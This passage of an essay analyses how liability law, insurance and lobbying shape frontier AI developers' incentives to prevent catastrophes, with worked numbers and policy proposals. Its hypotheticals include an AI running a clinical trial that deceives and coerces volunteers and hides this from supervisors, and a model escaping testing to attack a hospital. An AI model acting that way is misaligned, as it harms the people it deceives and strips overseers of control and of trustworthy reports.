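Developers have been less generous to individuals. OpenAI's standard terms cap a consumer's claims at $100 or the amount paid in the previous year, whichever is larger. But a contract binds only the people who agree to it, so it gives no protection against claims by third parties, who would be most of the victims of a catastrophe. Anthropic has also warned of large and unpredictable claims if its autonomous agents cause harm while acting for users, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. It is unclear how far contracts would protect the company in such cases.

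Developers can buy some insurance, but not much. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300m of cover for new AI risks through the broker Aon, though one of the newspaper's sources thought the true figure was much lower. Even $300m is less than the private cover for a single US nuclear site. In *Anthropic’s IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is “a signal”*, Sellers (2026) reports that an insurance executive at Liberty called Anthropic's warning a signal to the industry. Anthropic's directors' and officers' insurance is also becoming more expensive, but such insurers have rarely done much to make their customers safer.

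According to the same Financial Times report, OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle claims. OpenAI had discussed setting up a captive, an insurance company owned by the firm it insures. A captive leaves the risk with the firm, which avoids moral hazard, but no outside insurer checks how the firm behaves.

The developers' own money would not all go to victims, either. Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $750bn on computing power according to Mills, or $800bn according to Mowshowitz. If an accident left it with $100bn of assets and it owed victims $200bn, they would collect 50 cents on the dollar. If it also owed suppliers $300bn for broken contracts, and every creditor ranked equally, victims would collect only 20 cents. Suppliers with a claim on particular equipment would be paid first, leaving victims even less. The shareholders would lose everything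 in either case, so these commitments reduce what victims can collect without giving the company more reason to prevent the accident.

The commitments may also make it financially harder for developers to be cautious. Anthropic told investors that some contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, while its customers can cut their spending quickly. In the model by Evans and Gilpatric, firms take less care when their survival depends mainly on their profits.

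### Lobbying over who should pay

Developers have disagreed publicly about liability for catastrophes. In 2024 California legislators passed SB 1047, which would have required safety plans for the most expensive AI models and let the state's attorney general sue developers whose violations caused severe harm. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Elon Musk, who ran xAI, supported it. The governor vetoed it that September.

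Anthropic took a position between the two sides. It asked legislators to drop most penalties that would apply before any harm occurred. Under its proposal, a developer would be liable after a catastrophe if flaws in the developer's safety plan had contributed to it. This resembles a negligence rule and relies more on the threat of damages to prevent accidents. After legislators made some of the changes it wanted, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

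Wired reported in April 2026 that OpenAI was supporting an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would limit AI developers' liability for "critical harms". These included the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1bn of property damage. As introduced, the bill would protect a developer from liability for such harms if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety plan and a transparency report. OpenAI said it supported approaches that reduced serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill.

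The protection would have created strange incentives. Suppose a developer was careless but not reckless, and had published the required documents. If its model caused $900m of property damage, victims could sue it for the full amount under ordinary law, but if the damage were $1.1bn, they could recover nothing from it. Under a conventional cap, the firm would still pay up to the limit.

OpenAI's support suggests it considers this liability worth avoiding, but lobbying costs little compared with changing how a company builds its models. Anthropic may sincerely believe that developers should pay for the harm they cause. It may also expect strict rules to hurt its rivals more than itself, much as some large oil companies supported bonding requirements that fell mostly on smaller companies.

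Andreessen Horowitz has argued that the law should punish harmful uses of AI instead of regulating how developers build it. That approach is weak when the harm is very large, because a person who uses a model to make a weapon almost certainly couldn't pay the damages. The threat of damages therefore does little to prevent such harm unless the developer is liable too.

### Holding back at a cost

Developers have sometimes given up money out of caution. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed releasing a model that anyone could download, saying it needed more time for safety tests. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding security flaws in software. Neither company gave liability as its main reason, though lawyers may have raised it in private.

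Anthropic's dispute with the US government was more expensive. The company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon later designated the company a supply-chain risk. Amodei said the company refused because such surveillance was incompatible with democratic values and current AI was too unreliable to control weapons by itself. Fear of damages is an unlikely motive, since US law often protects military contractors from lawsuits over equipment the government ordered.

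In November 2026 Anthropic also delayed its next training run. A delay is a much stronger sign of caution than a warning to investors, because the developer can lose customers. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had revenue of $16.8bn in the third quarter, or about $5.6bn a month. If a delay cost it 5% of one month's revenue, it would lose $280m. For avoided damages alone to justify that loss, the delay would have to cut the chance of a $100bn payment by about 1 in 360. A company as worried as Amodei sounds might accept those odds, but it would also have other reasons to wait, including the survival of its own staff.

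Competition limits this kind of restraint. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow down the frontier only if the rest of the industry does too. Anthropic told investors that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to speed up its research. It also warned that a serious incident at any developer could bring a public backlash and new rules for all of them. Reactor owners had the same fear when they set up INPO. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to share safety research, but it lacks INPO's power to inspect its members.

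## Would frontier AI developers price catastrophic liability?

Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophe could cost more than its insurance would cover, but a developer prices only the part of a liability that it expects to pay. That share is q × d × min(L, A) / L, where q is the chance that victims win, d is the discount for delay, and min(L, A) / L is the fraction of the harm, L, that the developer's assets, A, can cover.

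Suppose an AI model does $5tn of harm, about a third of what COVID-19 cost the US by an estimate that the law professor Gabriel Weil uses (Weil, 2026, *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*). The developer has $500bn of assets, enough to cover a tenth of the harm, and victims have a 30% chance of winning. The developer therefore prices in 3% of the harm, before accounting for any delay. If the model does only $50bn of harm, the developer can pay in full and prices in 30%.

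The developer would still spend more to prevent the larger accident. If each accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, halving that chance is worth $75m a year to the developer for the $5tn accident and $7.5m for the $50bn one. The developer would therefore spend only ten times as much to prevent an accident that costs society a hundred times as much. Society should be willing to spend $2.5bn a year to halve the chance of the larger accident, while the developer would pay at most $75m.

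All these inputs are guesses, and some are probably too generous to the developer.

### How much money would be left?

Frontier developers are much richer than small Texas drillers. Trout estimated that a company can buy at most about $20bn of liability cover from private insurers, and asked in 2025 whether developers could pay a judgment of that size. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Trout was less sure about OpenAI and Anthropic, but Anthropic had $131bn on hand by the time it filed to sell shares, enough to cover such a judgment.

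A developer's market value is a poor guide to what victims could collect. Most of it reflects the profits investors expect, which depend on algorithms, reputation and staff who can leave for a rival. A catastrophe could destroy much of that value within days, as customers left and governments shut down the developer's models.

Suppose the accident cuts the developer's value from $500bn to $100bn. Victims can then recover at most $100bn, so the developer's expected payment to them is only $30bn, or 0.6% of a $5tn harm. Its owners lose the other $400bn even if nobody sues. For an accident this large, the loss of business value is therefore about 13 times as strong an incentive as expected liability. Together they equal less than 9% of the harm.

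After an AI accident, Alphabet or Microsoft would keep more of its value than a developer with no other large businesses. But if a separate subsidiary ran the AI business, limited liability might protect the parent company from claims. And if the accident killed everyone or stopped the courts from working, nobody could collect damages.

### What would victims have to prove?

The 30% chance of winning averages over very different accidents. If a model escaped from its developer's tests and attacked a hospital, victims would at least know whom to sue. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, is generally sceptical of using tort law (the law of civil liability) to govern AI, but he thinks the developer should be liable in such a case.

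Blame is harder to assign when a user's actions contribute to the harm. In one of Ball's examples, a start-up builds a sales agent on another company's model. A struggling business buys the agent and tells it to be more aggressive, and the agent defames competitors. The business, the start-up and the model's developer could each blame the other two. If the user were a terrorist group, victims could collect only by proving that the developer was also at fault.

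Under negligence law, victims must usually identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. Weil points out in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that US courts do not count not building the model as a reasonable precaution. The developer holds most of the evidence about safer alternatives.

Courts could make this easier by letting juries infer that a developer was careless when its model does something closely resembling a serious crime, as Ramakrishnan proposes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. Developers also cannot rely on the defence that their competitors were equally lax. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite a 1932 case in which a US court faulted a tugboat's owner for not having a working radio on board, although most tugboats lacked one. The court reasoned that a radio cost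 very little compared with the cargo it could have saved.

Some harms would leave victims with nobody to sue. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it, and OpenAI responds by rushing out a dangerous system. Meta's decision contributed to the harm, but no court would plausibly hold it liable.

### Lawsuits are slower than model releases

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, the model at issue in the suit over the 16-year-old's suicide, in May 2024. By the time his parents sued in August 2025, OpenAI had already released GPT-5. Litigation over a catastrophe could take far longer. Fukushima evacuees were still in court 15 years after the meltdown.

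At a discount rate of 7%, a five-year wait would reduce the 3% share to 2.1%, and a ten-year wait to 1.5%. For a start-up whose investors expect a 25% annual return, a five-year wait would reduce it to about 1%. Delay does weaken the incentive, but less than limited assets do.

Delay also makes the case harder to judge. Fathom, an organisation that promotes private oversight of AI, gives the example of a juror who must decide whether a developer's tests were reasonable ten years earlier, in a field that has since changed completely. Weil replies that developers respond to the liability they expect, so the law can influence them before any court has ruled. That is true if the rules are clear in advance, which is why he would prefer legislators to write them.

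### What a founder stands to lose

Founders still run several developers and own valuable stakes in them, which should make them more patient than hired executives. But they also believe they are in a race, and Trout argues that this belief distorts their decisions more than limited assets do. Trout suspects that neither Sam Altman nor Elon Musk would behave much differently if his company had to keep $20bn, or even $80bn, in cash in case of an accident.

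A developer's owners can expect to lose more from falling behind competitors than from catastrophic liability. Halving a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of losing a $500bn company is worth $250m a year. If the precaution delays a model and raises the chance of losing the race by one percentage point, it costs the owners an expected $5bn, or 20 times as much. Heavy losses add to the pressure, because a company that is losing money needs investors who still expect it to win. OpenAI's projections in 2024 implied that it could lose as much as $14bn in 2026.

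Trout offers suggestive evidence that the race leads developers to neglect catastrophic risks, including press reports of rushed safety tests and OpenAI's decision to disband its team for controlling future, superhuman systems. In the suit over GPT-4o, the parents allege that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into a week to launch a day before Google. Trout also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research given higher priority, but this shows what researchers want rather than how developers respond to liability.

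The developers least worried about catastrophe may also move fastest. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, describes this as a form of the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction is often the one who most overestimated the value of the prize. If most developers think a catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance and the boldest thinks 1 in 10,000, the boldest will price in only a tenth as much expected harm and will probably release its model first.

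### Which accidents could liability deter?

The table shows the share of harm priced if victims have a 30% chance of winning.

| Harm | Developer keeps $500bn after the accident | Developer keeps $100bn | Keeps $100bn and pays after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1bn | 30% | 30% | 21% |
| $50bn | 30% | 30% | 21% |
| $500bn | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| $5tn | 3% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

Liability could therefore encourage developers to prevent accidents that cause up to roughly $100bn of harm, and perhaps several hundred billion at the richest companies. In that range, the main obstacle is that victims must prove their case. If they had a 90% chance of winning, the developer would price most of a $50bn harm, but only 9% of a $5tn harm, even if the accident left all its assets intact.

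Liability for smaller accidents might also help prevent larger ones. Weil argues that tighter security against theft, stronger containment during tests and closer monitoring of AI agents reduce both kinds of risk. He cites a July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which safeguards and containment failed in ways that could also lead to a catastrophe. His argument is plausible, but BP's record shows that a company can keep injury rates low by preventing common accidents while neglecting rare ones.

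### Weil's plan to punish near misses

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes making developers pay for the largest risks before a catastrophe happens. Courts would award punitive damages when an AI system does modest harm in a way that suggests it could easily have done far more.

He imagines an AI system running a clinical trial. It struggles to find volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 of them, at a cost of $100,000 each, or $10m in all. The court finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1tn, an expected harm of $2bn. Divided among the 100 victims, that would give each another $20m in punitive damages.

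An award of $2bn makes the developer's expected payment equal to the expected harm only if a near miss is certain to happen and lead to a successful lawsuit. If using the system had a 10% chance of leading to such a lawsuit, the developer would expect to pay only $200m, and the court would have to award $20bn to raise the expected payment to $2bn. Rarer near misses require larger awards, which may exceed what the developer owns. If the developer has $500bn of assets and victims win 30% of the time, the expected payment can reach $2bn only if a near miss is at least 1.3% likely, which is nearly seven times as likely as the catastrophe.

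Weil accepts that his plan would work poorly if developers expected few near misses. Developers might also learn to prevent small failures without reducing the risk of a large one. He therefore proposes that courts base the award on how much the precautions against the small harm would also have reduced the large risk.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that such awards would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and in Weil's example they are 200 times the compensation. Trout also expects courts' estimates of catastrophic risk to vary so much that a developer might do better to spend money on lawyers than on safety.

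Weil replies that every policy for reducing a risk depends on some estimate of its size, and that a jury would at least have seen how the system failed. But Ramakrishnan argues that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new dangers, even though society depends on them to do so, and Weil's plan would make this worse. DuPont put off studying C8 when it had much less at stake than a developer would under Weil's plan, where an internal study that put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% could become the basis for a $2bn award.

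### A fee for each training run

Trout would instead have the government charge developers a fee, based on the expected harm, before they train a model above a certain size. The government would take on the liability for disasters that no private insurer could cover.

To set the fee, the government would regularly survey experts, including the developers' own. It would pay them using a formula called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which gives more money for answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted. In theory, respondents who expect most others to answer honestly earn the most by doing the same. Developers would have a reason to understate the danger, so the government could ignore each developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. The fees could help pay for safety research.

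If the estimates were right, the fee would solve the problems of proof, delay and limited assets together. A developer would pay $5bn for a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $5tn of harm, and would save $2.5bn by halving that chance. But if experts' estimates of the chance ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, the fee could be anywhere from $50bn to $50m. Trout acknowledges that the survey method needs more testing.

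### Insurance with a narrow mandate

Trout proposes a liability scheme based on nuclear law for catastrophes that private insurers could partly cover. The developer alone would be liable up to a cap, even if it had not been careless, and would have to carry insurance. Trout argues that raising the cap far above $200bn would make developers scale back their activity rather than take more care.

Weil thinks this is the wrong model for AI. He argues that engineers know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody knows how to do the same for an arbitrarily capable AI system, so developers should bear as much of the extreme risk as possible. If he is right, a higher cap may be beneficial because it gets developers to do less.

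Trout has since worked out what kind of insurance requirement might improve safety. A broad one, with low limits and many exclusions, would achieve little, because insurers would leave out catastrophes and the largest developers would insure themselves. Trout prefers a narrow requirement with these features:

- It would apply only to the few developers at the frontier.
- Each would need at least about $2bn of cover for specified catastrophes, including biological attacks and the failure of critical infrastructure.
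- A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurance company that it alone owned.

Insurers told Trout they might offer a few hundred million dollars of such cover, but probably not much more than $500m, for an annual premium of 6 to 10% of the limit. Trout therefore proposes encouraging developers to form a mutual, as reactor owners did, and threatening to make the insurance industry create a joint insurer if the developers refuse. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and so has an interest in the idea, although the company did not fund the research.

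As with nuclear insurance, the insurer's main power would be to refuse cover. Lower premiums would give developers little incentive to reduce risk, since halving a 1 in 1,000 annual risk would cut the fair price of a $2bn policy by only $1m a year. A mutual might hesitate to refuse cover, because its owners would be a handful of rivals, each wanting lenient inspections of its own models. Reactor owners faced a similar temptation, but they competed less fiercely and had a strong regulator.

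Weil also supports compulsory insurance, but only for harms that insurers can afford to cover. For larger harms the insurer is judgment-proof too, so its premium will not reflect the danger. For those he suggests making all frontier developers share whatever the responsible one cannot pay. If five developers had $500bn each, victims could recover up to $2.5tn instead of $500bn. The other four would have a strong reason to watch the responsible developer, although the most it could lose would still be $500bn.

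*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a more generous arrangement, in which the government would pay for losses above what insurers and the industry could cover. It cites nuclear power as a precedent, although US law does not commit the government to pay for damage above the cap at large reactors. This guarantee would compensate victims, but unless developers paid for it according to their risk, it would not give anyone a reason to prevent the accident.

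### Strict liability for catastrophes

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*. The bill would make frontier developers strictly liable if their models killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or did at least $1bn of property damage. It would cover general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train and were powerful enough to cause such harm.

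The bill would mainly raise q, the chance that victims win. They would not have to prove carelessness or a defect, and a developer could not argue that its model had acted on its own. A developer that published a model would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes caused by modified versions. It also could not use contracts to make its customers pay instead.

The summary of the bill mentions no insurance requirement, and nothing in it would stop a developer from running out of money. If several companies had developed the model, victims could collect the full sum from any of them, which would help if one of them was rich. The training threshold may become outdated as developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power.

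Ramakrishnan prefers a negligence rule, partly because AI models bring large benefits that their developers are not paid for. A model that finds software flaws can help both attackers and defenders. If its developer must pay for every attack but earns nothing from most of the attacks it prevents, it may withhold a model that would do more good than harm. Weil replies that governments can reward these benefits with grants and prizes instead of excusing developers from paying for harm.

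Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence probably gives better incentives than strict liability to a firm that a judgment would bankrupt, as Shavell's model predicts, because the firm would owe nothing if it took due care. But Weil points out that courts can require only the precautions they know about. Strict liability gives developers a reason to look for new ones, which AI safety may depend on.

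Other scholars doubt that one rule can suit every case. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, would apply different liability rules to different uses and harms. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect if it raises their insurance costs by more than the extra safety is worth.

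### Is tort law the wrong tool?

Ball's main objection is that AI will become a foundation for the whole economy, like electricity or the internet. He argues that the US has usually shielded providers of such technologies from liability for what their customers do with them. Without that protection, he argues, victims would sue whichever company had the most money, and judges and juries would make policy for an industry they did not understand. He also expects lawyers to stretch any definition of catastrophic harm until it covers ordinary accidents.

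These objections are strongest for everyday harms with many contributors. They are weaker for a model that escapes during testing, where Ball agrees that liability should apply. He has suggested that AI systems could negotiate contracts dividing the risk between developers and their customers, but says such contracts would probably not cover catastrophes.

In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball argues that liability alone only weakly deters extreme risks, because managers tend to avoid thinking about such enormous costs. This fits the evidence from BP and from Kunreuther and Useem's interviews. It is a reason to doubt that Weil's plan would be enough by itself, but not to protect developers from liability.

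Ball would rather have private bodies certify developers under government supervision. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed auditors. Weil objects that auditors chosen and paid by developers will be lenient, like the credit-rating agencies that approved bad mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Insurers, by contrast, lose their own money when they misjudge a risk. But cyber insurers had the same incentive, and most never learned to distinguish careful customers from careless ones.

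### What European law changes

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove that an AI provider's carelessness had caused harm. It abandoned the plan in early 2025. However, the EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly treats AI systems as products. Member states must put it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. Ball overlooked this directive in writing that, because the earlier plan was abandoned, European liability for software does not apply to AI.

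| Question | Answer under the new directive | Effect on the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Who can claim? | Individuals, or insurers and others who take over their claims | Excludes businesses' own losses |
| For what damage? | Death, injury, and damage to property or data not used for business | Excludes much of the harm from an attack on infrastructure |
| Against whom? | The maker of the product or of a defective component, or the importer if the maker is outside the EU | Can raise A, if a rich developer supplied the model |
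| What must they prove? | A defect and that it caused the damage, but not carelessness | Raises q |
| Is there a cap? | No. The old directive allowed one for deaths and injuries, and Germany set it at €85m | Raises what the developer can owe |
| Must the developer carry insurance? | No | Leaves A unchanged |

The rules on proof may matter most. Courts can order a developer to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if the developer refuses. They can also presume that the product was defective, or that a defect caused the damage, if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is probably right. A third party's misconduct does not reduce the developer's liability if a defect also contributed to the damage, but courts will have to decide whether a model that helps a terrorist is defective.

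In most cases, developers can still escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence could cover the kind of new failure that might cause a catastrophe. The directive also probably would not apply to a model that escaped during internal testing, because its developer would not yet have supplied it to anyone.

In a large accident, the directive's limits on who can claim could matter more than its easier rules of proof. Suppose a model does $50bn of harm, $10bn of it to individuals and the rest to businesses and governments, and all of them have a 30% chance of winning. If the directive doubles that chance for individuals only, the developer's expected payment rises by $3bn, from 30% of the harm to 36%. Businesses can still sue under national law, but they usually have to prove fault.

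Because the directive does not require insurance, a small company that builds a dangerous product on someone else's model could be as judgment-proof as West Fertilizer. Its victims could collect from the model's developer only if the model itself was defective.
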